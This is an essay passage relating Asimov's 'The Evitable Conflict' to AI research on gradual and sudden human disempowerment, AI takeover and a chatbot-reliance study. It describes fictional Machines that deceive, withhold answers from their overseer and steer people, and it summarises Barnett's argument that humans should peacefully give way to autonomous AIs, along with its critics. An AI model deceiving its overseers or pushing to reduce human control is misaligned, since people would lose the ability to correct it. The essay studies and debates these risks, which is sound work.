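The lack of consent is the easiest problem to fix. The world could vote on the Machines after a full and honest explanation, and it might well keep them, since there is no famine or unemployment under them. The vote would also answer Calvin's point about pride, because people can be proud of an arrangement they chose. But their grandchildren would not have voted, and a majority would have agreed on behalf of people like Vrasayana.

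Villafranca's case shows why consent isn't enough. Even someone who had voted for the Machines might find that one had treated him unfairly, and would then need someone else to hear his case. Officials rejected Villafranca's complaint because the Machine's second answer contradicted him, so in effect they let the Machine judge a complaint against itself.

The lack of a way back matters most when someone is unsure whether the Machines are right. Give life under human government 80 points out of 100, life under Machines that are right about the human good 100 points, and life under Machines that are wrong about it 20. Let *p* be the chance that they are right. If nobody can ever remove them, handing over power is a good bet only when

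100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 80, which means *p* > 75%.

If people could notice the mistake and go back to governing themselves, a wrong choice might cost them a few bad years and leave them with 78 points. Then it is a good bet when

100*p* + 78(1 − *p*) > 80, which means *p* > about 9%.

These figures measure only how well life goes, not freedom, so even someone who doesn't care about Pettit's theory has a reason to want the decision to be reversible. Secrecy prevents that, because people can't reverse a decision they don't know about.

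Emre Kaplan made a similar point about real AI in 2024 on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a discussion thread. Kaplan thought the changes AI brings would probably be irreversible, so it was worth taking more time to learn about AI first. To him, a 2 percent better chance of reaching a utopia mattered far more than getting there ten years earlier. Barnett answered that every action is irreversible in a sense, and that the same rule would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Michael_PJ replied that a delay might have been right if people could have used what they learned from it, and that caution can be correct even when things turn out well.

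### The case for giving way

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether humans need to stay in charge at all. He opposes violent disempowerment but distinguishes it from a peaceful kind, in which humans gradually lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but keep their rights and property. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he gives the example of a world where humans receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living.

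Barnett takes his comparison with landowning aristocrats from Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which uses it as a warning. The aristocrats owned nearly everything before the Industrial Revolution, but within one or two hundred years they hardly mattered. Barnett replies that many of them still lived well, because industry mostly created new wealth instead of taking theirs. He also thinks the AIs would deserve their share. In his view, people let children grow up, become independent and gain power, so they should not refuse the same freedom to an equally sophisticated mind just because it isn't biological.

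Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who have a child genetically engineered only to serve them, and who rewrite its wishes whenever it develops any of its own. Most people would be horrified. He thinks much research on AI safety treats AIs this way. He accepts that people should be cautious and extend freedoms to AIs gradually, since nobody has much experience with them.

Critics dispute several parts of this argument. David Duvenaud, a researcher who thinks AI could gradually disempower humanity, uses the same comparison as a warning. In an interview with Robert Wilbin, he points out that the aristocrats had land and political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, doubts that AIs would rise as the industrial classes did. Those classes earned wages, but people could copy AIs in huge numbers, which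 would push an AI's wages down to the cost of running it. Barnett says wages might stay higher for a while, or for good if regulations made new AIs expensive to create.

Guillaume Corlouer suggests that AIs could be very capable and have no conscious experience, in which case giving up power for their sake would benefit nobody. Barnett leans towards the view that preferences are what matter, even in a mind that can't feel pleasure or pain as people do. But he had already conceded, in the 2024 discussion below Carlsmith's post, that a future with no sentient beings could be perfectly peaceful and almost worthless.

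In that discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt said that a world run mostly by AIs might eventually be desirable, but that a peaceful takeover still alarmed him. He worried that the AIs might decide by legitimate means that humans used too many resources, reduce their rights, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett asked him to imagine silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as people do, and saw no reason to object if they became rich lawfully. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but said he was thinking about the responsibilities of the people who make them. He argued that if an oracle announced that a nursery full of babies would one day be extremely influential, everyone should take unusual care over their upbringing.

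Barnett's argument does little to support Calvin's view of the Machines. He wants people to give way partly for the sake of the AIs, who would have lives and goals of their own, but the Machines have no personality and nothing to gain. His peaceful AIs also win "fair and square", whereas the Machines cheated if they gave Villafranca a bad answer in order to ruin him.

Byerley, if he was a robot, is much closer to what Barnett has in mind. He could argue, plan and care for a friend, but by law he could own nothing and had no right to be on Earth. Barnett would presumably tell voters that Byerley's legal rights should not depend on what his brain was made of.

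But the First Law, which gave the best reply to Sparrow, is also a problem. It makes a robot safe to live under because the robot can't want to harm people, but the Second Law also makes the robot obey them. Barnett's engineered child is in much the same position. Sparrow sees "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own", and Byerley is an example. The Laws that would make him a trustworthy ruler would also make him a kind of slave, and without them he could have become a tyrant like any other politician.

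## How closely do the stories match what AI researchers call disempowerment?

When Byerley says that mankind has lost its say in its future, he is describing what some AI researchers now call disempowerment. Much of their work has been about a sudden version, in which AI systems outwit people and seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control slowly, without a great leap in technology or any AI plotting against them. "The Evitable Conflict" is closer to this than to a sudden takeover, because hardly anyone in the story notices that control has changed hands. However, the paper's argument depends on a point that Calvin never makes.

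### Why economies and governments serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though neither perfectly nor fairly. They attribute this partly to people steering these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly to the systems' need for people in order to run. They think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

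Their example is a cup of coffee. Someone can buy one because farmers, transport workers and baristas want to earn a living, and she has money to pay for it because other people want her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century.

Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to show up for work. Governments funded by oil need their taxpayers less and tend to listen to them less. Cultures have a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined everyone who believed in it would disappear along with its believers.

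AI that could do people's work and make their decisions would remove this dependence. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would have little to lose by ignoring its citizens. Attempts to fix one system could weaken another. For example, if the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. All this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

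The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, all for people. It grows to 1,000 units, but people's share falls to 20%. They now have 200 units, twice as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because the other 800 go to computing centres and other things that AI systems want. If people's share fell to 5%, they would have 50 units and be poorer than when they started. The paper calls disempowerment absolute when people struggle to meet their basic needs in an apparently rich economy.

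### The Machines, point by point

Byerley's officials have lost their work in much the same way as the politicians Kulveit and colleagues imagine, who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In that scenario, elections continue but matter less. In Asimov's story, Ching calls his post a sinecure, and Ngoma says of his Machine, "We do what it says." In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compares the process to what happened to kings, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. Szegeczowska, who says little is expected of her, is already such a figurehead. Byerley has more freedom, but according to Calvin he would lose it as soon as he used it against the Machines.

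The Machines also control people without force, through their hold on the economy. In the paper, companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it benefits them, and those that refuse lose out to competitors that use it.

Byerley's theory, that people who ignore a Machine get poorer results, describes the same pressure. If nothing else is happening, the Machines need no plan to get rid of their opponents. A director who distrusts the Machine loses money, a rival who trusts it takes his place, and after some years everyone in a responsible post does what the Machine advises. Villafranca, if he was telling the truth, is the exception.

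No one in the story can name the day on which people lost control. Officials took good advice and gradually had less to decide. Byerley becomes suspicious only because the Machines make a few small errors. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and prosperity could similarly hide a loss of control. They also expect that people may need another AI to review an AI's decision, whereas in Villafranca's case officials asked the same Machine again.

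The story departs from the paper on labour. The Machines have taken over judgment, but the officials still talk constantly about human workers. Men tend the yeast vats at Tientsin and dig the Mexican Canal, and Ngoma is glad of immigrants. So the Machines' economy still needs people, which by the paper's reasoning gives people some power. If the yeast workers stopped work, the East would go hungry. Calvin would presumably answer that the Machines take strikes into account, as they do disobedient directors. But the Machines would still have to keep the workers reasonably content, even if the First Law did not require it.

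### Four Machines and a million firms

Calvin explains the four Machines' behaviour by their motive. They share a goal and act deliberately for the good of humanity. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes people's loss of control to a great many firms, governments and individuals, each responding to its own situation. None of them has to want that outcome, or even think about it.

This makes it harder to know whom to blame or question. Byerley can put his problem to a Machine, even if it won't answer. Someone losing influence in the world the paper describes could question every company and AI system involved and get honest answers that only concerned quarterly costs.

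The two processes would also end differently. If life under the Machines became miserable, the First Law would make them change course, but market competition has no such law. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes this process as likely even if developers make AI do what its users want, and humanity as unlikely to survive it for long.

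Asimov also leaves out one of the forces that drive disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to give AI more power partly because rival countries are doing so. In Asimov's 2052 there is one world government, and the four Machines share their results. The Regions have old grudges, but none has to hand over more decisions for fear that another will do it first.

In a way, the Machines solve the problem described in "Gradual Disempowerment". The paper says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. It argues that making individual AI systems obedient won't be enough, because the whole economy has to go on working for people after it stops needing them. In Asimov's solution, four Machines built to serve the good of humanity run the whole economy. This keeps people fed and at peace, but it gives up the human influence that the paper also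 argues for keeping.

Some readers found the paper too abstract. One asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems that no one had chosen to obey, rather than with shareholders or a dictator. "The Evitable Conflict" has plenty of concrete steps, including a cave-in and a bankrupt factory, but it would not satisfy this reader because, if Calvin is right, a Machine intended each step.

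### Which kind of disempowerment?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates three things that people can mean by disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Bales's example of legitimate power is a basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their own good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

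| Kind | Under the Machines, if Calvin is right | Under Byerley, if he is a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Clear for their opponents, disputed for everyone else | Limited, because courts and voters can check him |
| Incapacitation | Hardly any, since even Vrasayana can earn a living | None |
| Disenfranchisement | Almost complete | Slight, since he holds one elected office among many |

The dispute about domination is over what makes power legitimate. Bales mentions a view on which power over someone is not domination if its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On that view, the Machines dominate Vrasayana but perhaps not Ngoma, who has lost nothing he values. On Pettit's view, they dominate both men, because neither man can contest what the Machines do.

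Bales is writing about AI systems that don't care whether people flourish, so he expects the three kinds to be linked. Disenfranchisement, for example, would make extinction more likely, because people who want humanity to survive would no longer be making the decisions. The Machines, by contrast, take away humanity's influence but make its survival more likely, if Byerley is right about the final war.

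His paper also helps explain why the Machines want so much control when a robot like Robbie doesn't. He argues that an AI is more likely to try to shape civilisation if its goals cover long periods and large areas. A program that advises on one share purchase in the next minute has no use for political power, but one that must make as much money as possible for ever might find it very useful. The original First Law mostly concerns the people a robot can see or works with. Calvin's version covers all humanity for all time, so a Machine that obeys it has a reason to take an interest in everything.

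Bales adds that an AI has the most reason to control people if its abilities are in a middle range. A weak system couldn't control them, and a very powerful one might leave them alone because it wouldn't need their labour or be threatened by their anger. The Machines are in the middle, because they need people to run the mines and vats, and the Society might one day persuade the public to abolish them. If U.S. Robots built an eleventh generation that needed neither workers nor public trust, it might have less reason to interfere in anyone's career, though the humanity version of the First Law would still give it some.

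Disempowerment can also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a permanent kind, in which people might remain numerous and "materially prosperous" but no longer have any meaningful influence over civilisation or any realistic way to get it back. Handing over decisions is not enough by itself, since people can often take them back. People also don't have to supervise everything to keep their influence, as long as they can, through their institutions, set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

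Calvin's account fits this category best. The world of 2052 is prosperous, its officials keep their titles, and she says that no one can stop the Machines. But the story gives much better evidence that people have lost their influence than that they can never recover it. Three officials tell Byerley how little they decide. His only evidence that the loss is permanent is Calvin's prediction that his ban on the Society, which he hasn't tried, would fail. Even a failed ban wouldn't settle the matter because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

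If the Machines later shut themselves down for humanity's good, as Asimov Reviews assumes, people would regain their influence, but only because the Machines chose to switch off. That is hardly what Sienicki and Sienicki mean by a realistic way for people to restore their influence.

### Could people simply ask?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people with trustworthy AI would let any of this happen. In the online discussion that followed *Gradual Disempowerment*, he supposed that engineers had solved "single-single alignment", meaning that one AI faithfully serves one person. A company director could then ask her AI what would follow if the firm handed over more decisions to machines. If it told her that she and everyone else would lose control, she would choose a different arrangement to keep her own power, even if she weren't public-spirited.

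Greenblatt worries more that a few people will use AI to take power from the rest. He also thinks keeping everyone alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output today. Another participant answered that food is a low standard. Keeping people as comfortable as they are now, the participant said, would cost roughly all of today's output, though that would be a smaller share of a much larger economy.

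One of the paper's co-authors replied that Greenblatt overestimates how much control individuals have. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, and institutions are the main developers and users of AI. The co-author imagined a helpful, law-abiding AI that agrees that humanity is losing control and says that the government needs massive reform. The AI then apologises that it can't help destabilise the government and offers mental health advice instead.

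A second co-author accepted that faithful AI might be enough, but was less sure that people would be able to follow its advice. If firms and countries can easily agree not to race each other, things may go well. If agreement is hard, they may race even though they clearly understand the danger.

A defender of the paper made the disagreement about competitive disadvantage more precise by proposing a contest between two teams of people and AI. Each week, the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and Team B does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would win but its people would end up without power.

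Greenblatt answered with two AI companies, one of which, B, wants its people to keep control. Suppose that B's lead over its rival is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and that the leader wins everything. If AI already does what its owners want, staying in charge costs B almost nothing, and it wins about half the time. If not, B has to stop for a month to make its AI trustworthy, which he guesses has a 50% chance of working. B must then start more than a month ahead, which is true in two of the six months in the range:

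2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

B's chance falls from a half to a sixth. Greenblatt regards this as a large one-time setback for B, and the people who lose do so because their AI was untrustworthy, not because competition steadily reduced their influence. The defender expected the pressure to cut corners on safety to continue.

### A question without an answer

Byerley did what Greenblatt recommends when he had the staff ask the Machine about the steel surplus, but he got no explanation.

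The remedy fails here because the Machine advising Byerley, the head of the world government, works for humanity rather than for him. If it judges that humanity would be better off not knowing something, it can withhold it from him and still obey the First Law. An AI that worked only for Byerley would not have had this reason to refuse him. The other Machines can't give him an independent opinion either.

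Greenblatt makes an exception for AI systems that deliberately give bad advice. If Calvin is right about Villafranca, the man in charge of a canal, the Machines have done this at least once. That makes them hard for researchers to classify as aligned or misaligned, since they may be completely loyal to humanity even while misleading him.

Byerley also asked his question late. U.S. Robots built the Machines in ten steps, and at each step its mathematicians could have asked the existing brain what the next one might do if people wanted to get rid of it. Nobody in the story mentions such a question. By 2052 even an honest answer would have been harder to act on, because the world's food supply depended on the Machines.

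A Machine's refusal to explain itself is still information, and a government could decide in advance how to respond to it. Any Machine that refused would lose control of part of the economy, starting with something small like mercury, until it explained itself. The Three Laws would let the Machines lie to avoid this, but they would then have to keep their lies consistent for years. Byerley has no such rule, and asks Calvin to work out what the refusal means.

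Susan Calvin tells Byerley that people have lost control, which the Machine would not tell him. In that sense the story supports Greenblatt, since someone does warn the ruler. But as far as a reader can tell, Byerley does nothing with the warning. He believes that destroying the Machines would wreck the economy, so he is in the position the second co-author feared, in which people understand the problem but find it too expensive to solve.

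### Handing judgment to a chatbot

No AI system runs the world economy, but researchers have begun to measure how people hand smaller decisions to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million of the public's conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

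Some AI researchers call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that his beliefs about reality are wrong, his value judgments are not really his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead him about what lives there, push him into caring less about the forest, or write a public comment for him that doesn't say what he thinks. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered by that loss.

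Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

Some of the patterns resemble Ngoma's reliance on his Machine. Users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, sometimes across 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and sent them with few or no changes. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Other users called it "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

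The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did after a conversation. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the researchers don't claim that these caused the rise. Different people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

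Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a thumbs-up more often than usual. Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences, so these ratings could encourage such conversations, though the researchers allow that people may simply like to defer. The ratings also suggest that the contentment of the officials on Byerley's tour is weak evidence that they have kept any influence. Ngoma and Szegeczowska are happy with their Machines, and Byerley complains that everyone makes light of the problem.

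If Calvin is right, all three kinds of situational disempowerment appear in the story. Mackenzie is wrong about what the Machine does. Szegeczowska may have learned her contentment from it. The directors of World Steel want to defy the Machine, but their defiance produces the result it intended.

Sharma and colleagues think that teams of people and AI will probably displace people working alone before AI displaces everyone. If the people in those teams mostly do what the AI suggests, important work could stop reflecting human values even while people still held every post. Each of the four Regions has such a team, a Vice-Co-ordinator and a Machine.

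### Who cites the stories today

Deseret News used "The Evitable Conflict" to introduce an article about AI in the March 2026 issue of *Deseret Magazine*. The article points out that AI already screens job applicants, manages supply chains and sets grocery prices, and that people give up a little control at each step "in exchange for convenience and efficiency." No one plans this loss of control, so the article's account resembles *Gradual Disempowerment* more than Calvin's explanation, though it doesn't use the researchers' term.

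The same article quotes Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist who led a working group on technology and ethics at Yale. He asks how a robot that obeyed the First Law would know whether someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier was an enemy or a medic. This matters for the comparison because the Machines differ from the indifferent process in the paper mainly in that they care for people, and that care depends on a Law that nobody knows how to build. The article also cites Leslie Fernandez, a Harvard lecturer whose 2023 dissertation covers AI in fiction. Fernandez writes that Asimov concentrated on how people and robots could live together without people having to be afraid.

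Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Asimov, though Dongre's essay on chatbots also discusses him. They name more recent forerunners, including Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 about humanity slowly losing its potential or its core values. Another is the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 predicted a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machines get better at producing whatever people can measure. They also mention Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "production web", a group of automated companies that trade mainly with each other and have no reason to protect human well-being.
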